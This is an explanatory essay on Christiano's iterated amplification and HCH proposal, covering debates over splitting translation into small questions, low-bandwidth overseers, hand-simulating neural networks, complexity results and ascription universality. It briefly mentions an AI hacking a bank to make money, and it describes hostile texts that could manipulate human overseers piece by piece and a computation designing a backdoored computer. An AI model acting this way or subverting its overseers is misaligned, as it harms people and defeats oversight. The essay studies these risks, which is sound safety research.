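Christiano did have a method in mind. It goes from the source text to a meaning, and then from the meaning to the target text. Dai asked him to work through the first half for a sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class", and what they did follows: they "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". The steps are:

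1. Someone receives the list of words and considers every place where it could be cut in two.
2. For each cut, they ask what the left part could mean and how plausible each meaning is, and then ask the same about the right part.
3. For each pair of meanings, they ask what the two parts could mean together and how plausible the combination is.
4. They compare the candidates for the whole sentence. They can ask what would follow if a candidate were true, how else the writer could have expressed it, and how often a database of texts uses such a construction.

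Whoever receives a shorter phrase repeats the process. They can also ask whether the phrase is an idiom or whether a grammar rule produces it from its parts.

The sentence has 20 words, so there are 19 places to cut it. If everyone started from scratch, the group would ask for the meaning of a phrase 3¹⁹ times, or about 1.2 billion. Christiano acknowledges that working through the whole tree is exponentially slow. But nearly all of these questions are repeats. The sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, and there are 1,330 ways in total to cut one of them in two. If people could look up earlier answers and kept the five most likely meanings of each phrase, they would consider about 33,000 pairs of meanings. A model that had learned to answer questions about short phrases directly would save much of that work too.

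The people who combine meanings don't need to see them in full, because a message can refer to another message without showing what is in it. Someone might see only this:

- **Left part:** a noun phrase that refers to [A].
- **Right part:** a verb phrase which implies that its subject did [B].

People answering the small questions can say that [A] did [B] without knowing whether the sentence is about children or chess. Judging whether the sentence is plausible is harder, because someone has to open the messages that [A] and [B] stand for and know something about children.

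The method should work well when nearby words settle an ambiguity. "Still" could mean "motionless", "even now" or a device for making whisky, but only "motionless" makes sense next to "sit" and "for more than a few seconds". Asking about idioms could also lead someone to the French *tenir en place*, which a word-for-word translation would miss.

The ambiguity in Dai's sentence is harder. Read literally, it means that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, and perhaps others could. But the writer may have meant that some children were undisciplined and that they couldn't sit still. If the target language can't preserve both readings, the translator has to choose one.

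Christiano expected the tree to find the literal reading but thought it would have to go "a lot deeper" to find the other one. He wasn't sure it could do that without searching a very large database for similar uses, or deliberately looking for nearby meanings the writer might have confused with the literal one. A fluent reader may see the other reading at once and never notice the literal one. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that people with a shallow understanding of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. A tree with the same limitation would have no reason to look for a second reading.

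Christiano's confidence came partly from a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he suggests a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. That is encouraging, but always having another question to ask doesn't guarantee that the answers will combine into a good translation. His example also covers only working out what the English sentence means, not writing it well in another language.

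Dai also objected that to translate this way, the model first has to learn to apply linguistics, which might be harder for it than learning to translate. A tree could then be capable of translation in principle while the model trained on it fell behind its rivals. Christiano accepted this as a general limit on iterated amplification. Without it, he said, the whole problem would be mostly trivial, because people could leave the design of safe AI to HCH. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2018, since language models can both translate and discuss grammar. But a model that explains grammar well doesn't necessarily translate by applying its explanations.

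Dai also worried that linguists might all be wrong about some concept. Everyone in the tree would then make the same mistake, so asking more people wouldn't help. Somebody would have to trace a bad translation back to the answer that caused it.

### Why each person sees so little

Translators could divide a novel into chapters and lose very little, but the loss Dai describes comes from cutting the work into much smaller pieces. William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that people had interpreted Christiano's proposal in two ways. In one, a high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the task as the time allows. In the other, a low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a limited set, though it can pass other material along unread.

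The messages are this small for security. A long input might contain something that turns a person against the task, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, and that person could then pass it on to others. Showing the same argument to ten copies of one person is no protection, because it may persuade all ten. Christiano therefore proposes letting people read only messages so simple that others can check in advance whether any of them is dangerous.

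He felt fairly safe with about 10⁸ possible messages and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders converts these numbers into amounts of text:

| Possible messages | Typical English | Any words from a list of 10,000 | Any lowercase letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10⁸ | 10 words | 2 words | 5 letters |
| 10³⁰ | 38 words | 7 words | 20 letters |

At the safer limit, nobody could read the whole sentence about the children, because only the first eight of its twenty words would fit.

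Christiano based the lower figure on what a team could test. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. He guessed that if they were trying to write dangerous questions, they would succeed between ten and a thousand times as often as people writing at random, so a year of their work would be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random questions.

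For this plan to work, subquestions have to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano suggested a rough measure of complexity, which he expected someone to replace with a better one. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a person asked to make up a question at random would produce Q. Its complexity is then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

so a question that comes up often counts as simple. Suppose that half the time the person makes up a question and then picks one of its N subquestions. A subquestion Q′ that could come from many different questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on has a probability of at least

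μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Q′ is then simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With 16 subquestions, someone who sees only Q′ should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing where it came from. "What can 'sit still' mean?" easily passes, because it could come from thousands of sentences. But the safer a subquestion is on this measure, the less it reveals about the sentence it came from, and a translator's intuition depends on that context.

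### Replacing the person with a table

If an overseer can receive only a limited number of different messages, somebody could record the overseer's answer to each one in a lookup table and use the table instead. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that repeated use of such a table could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

At the lower limit, people could write the whole table. At 30 seconds each, 10⁸ answers would take about 830,000 hours, or a year's work for about 400 people. The table would contain everything the tree gets from its human members. A gifted translator could contribute the meanings of short phrases and some rules for combining them, but nothing that would occur to them only when reading a whole paragraph.

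The table could still do a lot, because people can build long computations from a few simple steps. But Saunders thinks it is misleading to say that an AI trained this way learns to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn that. After drawing this distinction, he was more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work.

Christiano thinks a low-bandwidth tree could still recognise pictures. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about an image. One debater might say the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then say that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge can look at it. Christiano believes the honest debater can win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the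 same chain of claims from the pixels to the conclusion that the image shows a cat.

Translators have nothing quite like a pixel, whose value can be read without interpretation. They can look up how other people have used a phrase, but they then have to work out what it meant in each example.

Limiting people to small messages may lose a translator's skill and still leave the system open to manipulation. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $5,000 of it for Dai's post and the surrounding discussion, and $2,000 for Saunders's. The other $3,000 went to the commenter eric_langlois, who argued that a useful tree could probably carry out any computation that someone described to it. A hostile text might then work like a computer program, with each person seeing only a harmless step while the group as a whole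 followed the attacker's instructions. The group might also find the attack harder to notice because nobody sees much of the text.

### What Christiano gives up

Christiano conceded much of Dai's case. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* quotes his answer: "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway." He accepted that the tree would lose some abilities and that its translations would get worse. After enough rounds, it might contain no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion or so most common questions.

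He hoped the tree could regain these abilities from outside sources. If its members can still reason well in small steps, they can work out how to learn from dictionaries, texts and human translators, and the AI can store what it learns in whatever form works best, even if nobody can read it. French would then be something the AI learns about the world, like geography, and no longer part of the overseer.

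Dai raised two problems with this plan. First, members who can only carry out literal instructions add little, so it isn't clear why they should do the learning when an ordinary learning program could do it directly. Second, an outside translator is also a person, so a hostile text could manipulate them if they read long passages, and the AI could learn from their corrupted answers. But if the translator reads only fragments, their skill is lost again.

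In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, one commenter argued that iterated amplification could be safe if it cut tasks finely enough, or competitive with the best systems if it didn't, but apparently not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular learning techniques, not every source of skill. He thought that deciding how far to trust a human translator who might have been manipulated was a separate problem, which people would face even without AI. His position is consistent, but it excludes the obvious way to get a good translator, which is to imitate whole human translations.

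Dai used French to illustrate a larger concern about corrigibility, by which he meant being helpful to users and keeping them in control. Interpreting a request takes much the same unspoken knowledge as translating a sentence, and an overseer without it could be too literal. In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano regards this as a lack of competence, not a failure of corrigibility, and thinks a reasonably capable system could avoid it. He accepts that a system needs some level of competence before its good intentions lead to good results. But a tree that has lost this unspoken knowledge may take longer to reach that level.

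### Learning a language from a book

Christiano hopes that skills can be relearned from outside sources. Machine Translation from One Book, by Tanzer and colleagues, tests a similar idea by measuring how well a language model can translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the internet. A model that has not been trained on Kalamang starts in much the same position as an overseer who has lost their knowledge of French.

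*Cartridges* (2025) uses the test and lists its materials, which include a bilingual word list, 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and a full grammar of Kalamang covering its sounds, word formation and sentence structure. Because the grammar is long, there are also shorter selections. One, of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the whole word list. Another, of about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters that the test's designers thought most important for translation.

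A linguist had therefore already put the language's rules into words, which is much of what a question tree needs. But Aycock and colleagues found that most of the benefit of these materials came from the parallel sentences, not the grammatical explanations.

This counts against a tree that relies mainly on stated rules. It counts less against Christiano's version, which also asks for sentences that use a particular construction. The tree could easily look through 375 examples, but somebody would still have to see which of them resembled the new sentence and how. A language model does that step with a sense of similarity it has learned from many other languages. The models may also have used the explanations poorly, and a trained linguist might learn more from the same pages.

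*SIEVE* (2026), a newer method for teaching a model from written material, divides the Kalamang materials into groups of word translations, individual grammar rules and example sentences. A tree would have to divide them much more finely. If the shorter selection's 50,000 tokens come to about 35,000 words, people who could read ten words at a time would need about 3,500 messages just to cover it. A model that translates Kalamang in the usual way can use the whole sentence and its reference material together, so its results don't show whether people working from fragments could translate it too.

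Christiano later described a case without any paired sentences, in which a model has read a great deal of English and of Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but nobody speaks both. One debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and another that it means "minor success". They could cite passages that use the word, but each would be only weak evidence, and to interpret it they would have to agree on what the surrounding words mean. The model might not even be able to find the right passages, just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can't list all the texts that taught them a word. Christiano said he knew of no method for this kind of problem that would keep working as models improved.

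## Can a tree of humans compute whatever a neural network computes?

Dai brought up "human neurons" as a last resort, but a large enough group of them could reproduce a network's answers if given its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This is true whether the network translates, plays Go or reads X-rays.

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a simple function f:

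y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest alone. One person can do all this by asking others for the inputs. Take an invented network with two inputs, 3 and 1, and two neurons in the middle:

- **What is the output?** 3, because 0.5 × 4 − 3 × 0 + 1 = 3. The person who gave this answer first asked two questions:
  - **What is the value of neuron A?** 4, because 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4.
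  - **What is the value of neuron B?** 0, because −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1, which is negative.

The method works for any number of layers, because the group starts with the inputs and can use each layer's values to find the next layer's. Language models also multiply neurons' values by one another, but people can do that too.

People who round their numbers can match the network as closely as they like, but not exactly. Suppose each neuron has n inputs, no weight is larger than w, and everyone rounds by at most r. An error of δ in one layer then becomes at most nwδ + r in the next. With 1,000 inputs and weights of up to 0.1, errors could grow a hundredfold per layer. To guarantee a ten-layer network's output to within 0.001, people would need about 21 decimal places. In practice most rounding errors cancel out, and far fewer digits are enough.

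Workers in a tree can divide up both a large multiplication and the long sum inside a neuron. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied question trees, each worker has 15 minutes. A worker who has to find 351 × 5,019 asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then asks for the sum of those two answers and 5,019. At one multiplication a minute, one worker can't get through a neuron with 784 inputs in 15 minutes, but if workers halve the list of inputs six times, 64 people get 12 or 13 products each.

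### The cost of asking twice

A small network for reading handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, followed by 100 neurons in a middle layer and ten outputs. It needs

784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400

multiplications. One person doing one a minute without a break would take about 55 days. A group of 6,400, with 64 people for each middle neuron, could finish in about 40 minutes.

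These figures assume that the group computes each middle neuron once and that all ten output neurons use the result. In weak HCH, an answer goes only to the person who asked for it. The ten people at the outputs would each ask for the same 100 values, so the bottom of the tree would contain 10 × 100 × 784 = 784,000 multiplications. In a comment on Christiano's definition of HCH, Vaniver described the same waste in mathematics, where a group could prove one minor result thousands of times in different branches.

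Extra layers make the waste enormous. In a network with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, finding one output means asking 1,000 questions, each of which leads to 1,000 more, until the tree ends in 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ multiplications. If all eight billion people on Earth did one a minute, they would need about 240 trillion years. If they shared results instead of recomputing them, each layer would take a million multiplications and the whole network about 10⁷, which one person could do in 19 years at the same rate.

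Sharing still leaves a lot of work for networks of the size people now use. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word it writes. If everyone on Earth did one multiplication a minute, that would take about 12 minutes.

### Sharing results without reading them

The simplest way to share a layer's results is to send the full list to everyone who needs it. In the ten-layer network, that means sending 1,000 numbers to each of 1,000 people, and a low-bandwidth overseer can't read a message that long.

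Pointers, such as the [A] and [B] in Christiano's translation example, avoid this because a worker can pass them on without reading what they point to. A pointer can also lead to a list's first item together with another pointer to the rest, so a worker can go through a very long list one item at a time.

Pointers prevent repeated work only if the group also saves its answers, so that the second person who asks for a neuron's value gets the stored result. Ought points out that saved answers are especially useful when the worker never opened the pointers, because the same response works whatever the pointers contain. For example, to find the length of a list, a worker asks whether it is empty. If it isn't, the worker asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds 1. Once someone has done this, the group can reuse the steps for every list. Similarly, a worker can find a weighted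 sum by multiplying the first pair of numbers, asking for the weighted sum of the rest, and adding the two results.

The people in the tree therefore contribute very little of their own. Tables for adding and multiplying single digits have 100 entries each, and the rules for carrying, splitting lists and looking up weights might add a few hundred more. This fits easily within the 10⁸ messages that Christiano considered fairly safe. Low bandwidth may deprive the tree of a translator's skill, but it doesn't limit which calculations the tree can do.

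With pointers, the tree can run any program. Ought's argument uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each person carries out one step and needs to see only the current place on the tape.

This doesn't settle whether Christiano's impoverished overseer is still universal, a question he raises in *Universality and security amplification*. The overseer is universal if enough copies of it could form arbitrarily intelligent groups. In that case, a table of answers to simple questions would be a "core" for reasoning, and using the table often enough would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Christiano thinks that finding a small core requires a better understanding of intelligence. The rules of arithmetic don't provide that understanding, because they let a group run any program without helping it decide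 which program to run. He guesses that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core people understand and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from humans.

### What distillation has to learn

Distillation can also remove the repeated work. In the first round, people calculate the values of first-layer neurons for many sample inputs, and the model X learns to give those values directly. In the second round, someone who needs the value of a second-layer neuron asks X for 1,000 first-layer values and combines them. After ten rounds, X can answer questions about the outputs. If each of the 10,000 neurons needed 10,000 worked examples, people would do about 10¹¹ multiplications. The full tree would need ten billion billion times as many.

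The saving depends on X being able to learn the intermediate questions. In the 64-item puzzle, each subquestion had the same form as the question it came from, but a network's neurons needn't have anything in common. Training rewarded the network only for its outputs, so learning to compute one neuron's value may not help X compute another's. In that case, X would have to learn 10,000 separate functions accurately enough that errors in the early layers didn't ruin the later ones.

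Intermediate questions can also make a task easier to learn. Suppose a model has to determine whether a row of 40 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This is often hard to learn through ordinary training on final answers alone. But the number is odd exactly when one half of the row has an odd number of ones and the other half doesn't, and the model can learn that rule on very short rows first. Whether decomposition helps X learn depends on finding questions like these, and a network's neurons may not correspond to them.

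Copying a network neuron by neuron would be a poor way to train a competitive model. Once trained, X might run as fast as the original network, which would meet Hubinger's standard of performance competitiveness. But training X would take far more resources than copying the original network's weights, which the group would need from the start.

### Mistakes

A long calculation also goes wrong more often. If people make an independent mistake in one multiplication out of every 1,000, the chance that all 79,400 in the digit network are right is

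0.999⁷⁹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁵

A small mistake in one pixel's value rarely changes which digit the network predicts, but a misplaced decimal point near the output could easily change it.

The group can repeat each step and take the majority answer. If a person is wrong with probability p, at least two out of three people are wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

which is about three in a million here. The chance of getting all 79,400 multiplications right rises to about 79%. With five people on each step, it rises to 99.9%. So for five times the work, the group can turn a calculation that would almost certainly contain mistakes into one that almost certainly doesn't. Larger networks need only a few more repetitions per step.

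Voting helps much less if people make the same mistakes, as copies of one person probably would. They could use different methods, such as multiplying the numbers in the opposite order or checking the product by division.

Arithmetic is also unusual in having one right answer. Christiano has suggested letting three copies each propose an action, discuss the proposals and vote. He gives a case where this fails, in which there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, voting can't reduce the chance of a bad result below 1%. Judgments about a translation or a Go position may be more like this case than like multiplication.

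### What the complexity results assume

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A problem is in PSPACE if the memory needed stays within the same kind of limit, however long the computation takes. A problem is in EXP if the number of steps grows no faster than 2 raised to a fixed power of n, such as 2^(n³). Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP.

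In 2020 Hubinger used these classes to work out what several safety proposals could achieve in theory, including amplification based on imitation. He made some strong assumptions:

- **The person** can reliably solve any problem in P and follows the chosen strategy without error.
- **The model** can be as powerful as necessary, and the person can consult it during training. A consultation takes the person only the time to write the question and read the answer.
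- **Training** is perfect, so the model answers every question exactly as the person would with the model's help.
- **Messages** in weak HCH are plain text, short enough for the person to read and write in full. In strong HCH they can also contain pointers to text of any length.

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. The person receives a complete description of a Turing machine partway through its computation, including the contents of its tape. They carry out one step, then ask the model how the machine will finish from there. This chain of questions can be extremely long, but each message only has to hold the tape's contents, which are short enough to read for problems in PSPACE.

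*Weak HCH accesses EXP* improved the result by having the person ask for less at a time instead of sending the tape. To find out what the machine is doing at step i, the person asks three questions about step i − 1: one about the machine's state and the symbol it was reading, one about what was to the left, and one about what was to the right. A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps could fill more tape than anyone could copy, but the number of any step has at most 31 digits and fits easily into a question. The people simulating a neural network likewise ask for the value of one neuron instead of sending each other whole layers.

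Strong HCH goes further still. Because pointers let the person move along a tape of any length, it can solve every problem that some program is sure to finish solving. The results for different kinds of amplification are:

| Arrangement | What people can send | What it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of one unaided person | Nothing | Problems in P |
| Weak HCH | Short text | At least every problem in EXP |
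| Strong HCH | Text and pointers | Every problem that a program can be sure to solve |

Nobody could train a model that comes close to this. A tree with three questions per step over 2¹⁰⁰ steps would have far more branches than there are atoms in the universe, and the proof avoids building it by assuming that the model already answers perfectly. Some problems in EXP are also provably outside P, so no trained model could solve every problem in EXP efficiently. An argument that HCH would be safe if training were perfect therefore doesn't show that a real model would be safe. Hubinger accepts this and says people need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. He sees the proofs as something like analogies, useful for comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory.

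Researchers are still working on better results. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers when schemes for supervising stronger systems have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be.

The theorems add little to the case for simulating a neural network. The number of steps needed to run a network grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so the task is in P, and Hubinger's idealised person could do it without help. But complexity classes describe only how work grows with the size of the problem, and real people have limited time. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, but would take a person longer than a lifetime. People can also solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P. The counts of multiplications are therefore a better guide than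 the complexity classes to what an actual tree could do.

### Is learned intuition an obstruction?

Christiano uses "obstruction" to mean a line that amplification can't cross. The line divides all the policies, or ways of responding to questions, that a model could run efficiently into a weaker group and a stronger group. Amplifying a weaker policy never produces anything as good as even one of the stronger policies. More rounds won't help, because distillation gives the next round a policy that is still in the weaker group.

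In his example, a person's brain contains a random yes-or-no answer for every string of zeros and ones. The only way to get an answer is to read the person the whole string, at one digit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts ten minutes, nobody can finish reading a string of 601 digits. Knowing the answers to shorter strings doesn't help, because every answer is random, and adding people doesn't help either. The group has no way to obtain the missing answer, however well it calculates.

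Dai's translator is a milder case, because the meaning of a sentence depends heavily on the meanings of its phrases. People who see only fragments can therefore still work out much of what the sentence means.

How much an obstruction matters depends on what the group is missing. If the group lacks only random noise, Christiano says, any other noise would do just as well. If it lacks detailed knowledge of human values, he thinks an AI could manage for a while with simple aims such as avoiding anything terrible and leaving people in control. He is more worried about knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it could lose out to one that has it. A Go player's sense of who is ahead is this kind of knowledge.

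The neuron-by-neuron method shows that a group of people can reproduce a network's intuition if they have its weights. Without the weights or examples to learn from, people who see only the image can't tell which weights training would have produced. If each of the digit network's 79,400 weights could take any of 1,000 values, there would be 10²³⁸²⁰⁰ possible settings. They could still read the digit, because they learned to read as children. In Go, or in a language none of them speaks, they would have no comparable experience and would have to learn from data.

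The obstacle Christiano finds most interesting is a concept slightly too complicated for any single copy of the person to understand. He imagines people who have never encountered calculus, each working for one day, writing a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them may ever understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group. People simulating a Go network do something similar, since together they produce expert judgments that none of them could make or explain. But they follow instructions produced by training, while the textbook writers would have to work out their own.

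Developers who have trained a network have its weights, and they don't need many people to run it. One version of Christiano's scheme lets people in the tree run ordinary programs, and a computer can do ten million multiplications in a fraction of a second. Anyone in the tree could then evaluate a Go position by running the network. The tree would match the network perfectly, but only because the people in it would be trusting the output of the system they were supposed to supervise.

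## Does running a network by hand amount to knowing what it knows?

People can calculate a Go network's outputs by hand without learning anything about Go. Yudkowsky suspects that a powerful question tree would work the same way, and that the good intentions of the people in it would then have no influence on what the tree did.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines intelligent people who start out knowing only arithmetic and each work for a single day, long enough to learn algebra. He asks how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes. He picked it because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but no similar picture would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization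 in a design. He could see the group succeeding only if its members ran an AI program that none of them understood, much as an "immortal dog" might be trained to operate a Turing machine.

Yudkowsky borrows from the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, producing replies that read like a fluent speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese, but the person inside can't steer it. If the room orders dinner, the person can't ask for a favourite dish, because they don't know which symbols concern food. Similarly, kind people operating a machine that applies Hessian-free optimization can't tell whether it does so for good or ill. Letting them change a symbol wouldn't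 help, because they wouldn't know which one.

Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. His case rests on his view that bad behaviour comes from searching for whatever scores well, regardless of side effects. He wants to start with weak helpers that don't search this way, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful search, and repeat. He accepts that if the helpers did start a harmful search, the scheme would face the original problem again. So this dispute, like the one about Go, depends on how far people can split up thinking, which Christiano wanted to test.

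He predicted that people could learn to split a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors, and that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years. Two years later, none had appeared, and Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics problems but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

Some of the disagreement is about how long each person has. One commenter was fairly confident that scientists working for a week each could make any discovery that humans can make, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. The ten-minute group would have almost 10,000 times as much thinking time in total. But the commenter worried that ten minutes is too short to absorb what others have found, so the knowledge would exist only in the pattern of messages.

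Christiano replied that people can spread knowledge across a group if they can formalise it. One person can track one condition that a theory must meet, and someone else can track another. On this view, people could reach the same conclusions by slow formal steps, and intuition only gets them there faster. He recognised that this creates another problem, because people who manipulate formulas might not notice that a theory they are using does more than make predictions.

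In Yudkowsky's example of the danger, someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and gets one that also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. Christiano's answer is an overseer that is smarter than the AI and can see into its workings. This would be enough only if the overseer knew whatever the AI knows.

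### What a computation believes

Christiano tries to define this kind of knowledge in *Towards formalizing universality*. A question-answering system A is ascription universal if it is better informed than any simple enough computation C, no matter which beliefs someone might reasonably ascribe to C. Here A could be a tree of people and C could be a network that plays chess.

People can find out what the tree believes by asking it in English. A chess network can't answer in English, so Christiano allows many other ways of ascribing beliefs. One is to assume that the network is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe to choose its moves, perhaps that a pawn is worth three tempi (turns). If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, it is also reasonable to say that the program knows the number is prime. People can also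 ascribe beliefs to one part of a computation, such as the part that arranges data in memory.

Christiano has no exact rule for which ascriptions of belief are reasonable. As a guide, he says the computation, rather than the ascription, should do the hard work of arriving at the beliefs. If someone had a codebook that turned chess moves into accurate weather forecasts, the information about the weather would come from the codebook. Silly ascriptions do no harm, though, because a tree has trouble matching only computations that have done real work. The beliefs that silly ascriptions produce are no more accurate than guesses, and a tree can easily be better informed than that.

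By this definition, running a network is different from knowing what it knows. A crowd running AlphaZero by hand would write down all of its internal numbers, but nobody in the crowd could say whose king was safer unless they also had the weights that McGrath and colleagues used to read king safety from those numbers. The crowd would therefore give the same verdicts as the network but know less than it does.

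### When one set of beliefs is better informed

It would be too strict to require the tree to be more accurate about everything. Even a good forecaster who learns a true fact will revise some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines "better informed" from the point of view of a judge. The tree's beliefs dominate the network's if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X and every suitable fact Φ. The symbols mean:

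- **X** is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, such as 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise.
- **E** gives the judge's expectations, **E₁** the tree's, and **E₂** those that someone has ascribed to the network.
- **Φ(E₁, E₂)** is a simple fact about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the network gives White an 80% chance".
- **The vertical bar** means "given that the judge has learned this fact".

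The left side is the judge's own estimate of X after learning the fact. The right side is the estimate the judge expects the tree to give. If the two are always equal, nothing the judge could learn about the network's beliefs would be a reason to depart from the tree's answer.

Suppose a tree gives White a 60% chance in each of 200 chess positions that can't end in a draw. The network's estimates vary, and the judge expects them to be right:

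| Number of positions | Tree's estimate | Network's estimate | Wins the judge expects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 80 |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 40 |

Over all 200 positions the judge expects 120 wins, or 60%, so the tree looks accurate. But if the judge learns the network's estimate is 80%, the left side of the equation is 0.8 and the right side is 0.6. The tree fails because it can't distinguish positions that the network can. If the judge expected 60 wins in each group, the differences between the network's estimates would be noise, and the tree would pass this test.

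The condition has to hold for every X, including who has the safer king and whether a sacrifice will work, so it is hard to meet even when the tree copies the network's final outputs exactly.

The definition is also too demanding, because the tree has to know everything the judge knows. A commenter pointed out that the tree would fail if the judge had just thought of a random number. Christiano agrees that a better definition would relax this requirement. He also sees that it causes trouble for a low-bandwidth overseer. A translator who can use their skill only on whole sentences will know things that a tree of people reading ten words at a time does not, so the tree can't be universal from the translator's point of view. Someone would have to judge it from a viewpoint as limited as the tree's, and then explain why that viewpoint is good enough. Christiano thinks this is probably all right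 but admits that it risks begging the question.

If a tree did meet the condition, it would give some protection against deception. In one of Christiano's examples, C designs a computer with a backdoor for attackers. If C's design gives good reason to think the attack would work, the tree would know about it. C might still get lucky by relying on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that turns out to be true.

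### How much larger the tree may be

No fixed tree can be better informed than every computation, because someone can always build a larger computation. Christiano therefore lets the tree grow with the computation C. In the practical version, the tree's members can also use C as a hint, for instance by inspecting the network's internal numbers and training data.

But he wants the tree to be only slightly more powerful than C. He compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown. For idealised trees, he hopes that a budget of kn would be enough to dominate a tree with a budget of n, for some fixed k above 1. If k were 3, a million-hour computation would need a tree with three million hours. If the required budget grew with the square of n instead, it would need a trillion hours, and the method would stop being competitive as networks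 grew.

Christiano doesn't think any of the practical schemes he lists would meet the standard without further ideas. He splits the problem into whether the tree would be universal if every search inside it were perfect, and whether real trees could find what they need by looking inside the network.

### Four computations to understand

In three of Christiano's four cases, C searches for a program f that would have predicted past answers well, then uses f on new questions. The cases differ in how f works, which makes f easier or harder for the tree to follow.

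**Explicit deduction.** Suppose f detects bluffs at poker. It reasons from the rules of the game and the assumption that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. People can test the assumption on past hands. Say they give it a 1% chance of being true at first. If true, it should identify Bob's bluffs correctly 90% of the time, and otherwise 50%. If it is right in 18 hands out of 20, the results are

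(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.5)² ≈ 1,570

times as likely if the assumption is true. Its probability then rises from 1% to about 94%. The tree can now follow f's deductions and draw the same conclusions. This is a sound argument, provided that the people can see the training data and know which assumptions f makes.

Suppose f simulates a room containing Alice and Bob, atom by atom. The tree can confirm the physics in the same way, since it can work out what the model predicts. But f's results also contain a great deal of information about what Alice and Bob are doing, all of it in the form of facts about atoms. To interpret it, the tree needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects groups of atoms to facts about people. It can test a candidate rule by checking whether the rule also explains things it was not made to explain.

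That part is an ordinary argument from evidence. Christiano then hopes that finding the bridge won't be much harder than finding the physics. He reasons that f had to explain facts about people to be selected, so it must already contain part of the bridge. This is plausible, but it sets no limit on how long it would take to find the rest.

In the hardest case, the program f fills in a table of numbers to forecast something like whether the stock market will rise today. Each row and column stands for some statement about the world, though nothing in the program gives the statements in words. The number where row i meets column j is supposed to be the probability that statements i and j are both true. The known facts and the rules of probability limit what the numbers can be. Among the tables that fit those limits, f picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from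 the whole table, and reads the forecast from that table's corner.

A small invented example shows that this can give sensible answers. If one statement has an unknown probability p and another is certainly true, the determinant is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. If two uncertain statements have probabilities p and q and can't both be true, the determinant is pq(1 − p − q), which is largest when p and q are both one third. These are reasonable estimates for someone who knows nothing else, although the program contains no rule about treating possibilities evenly.

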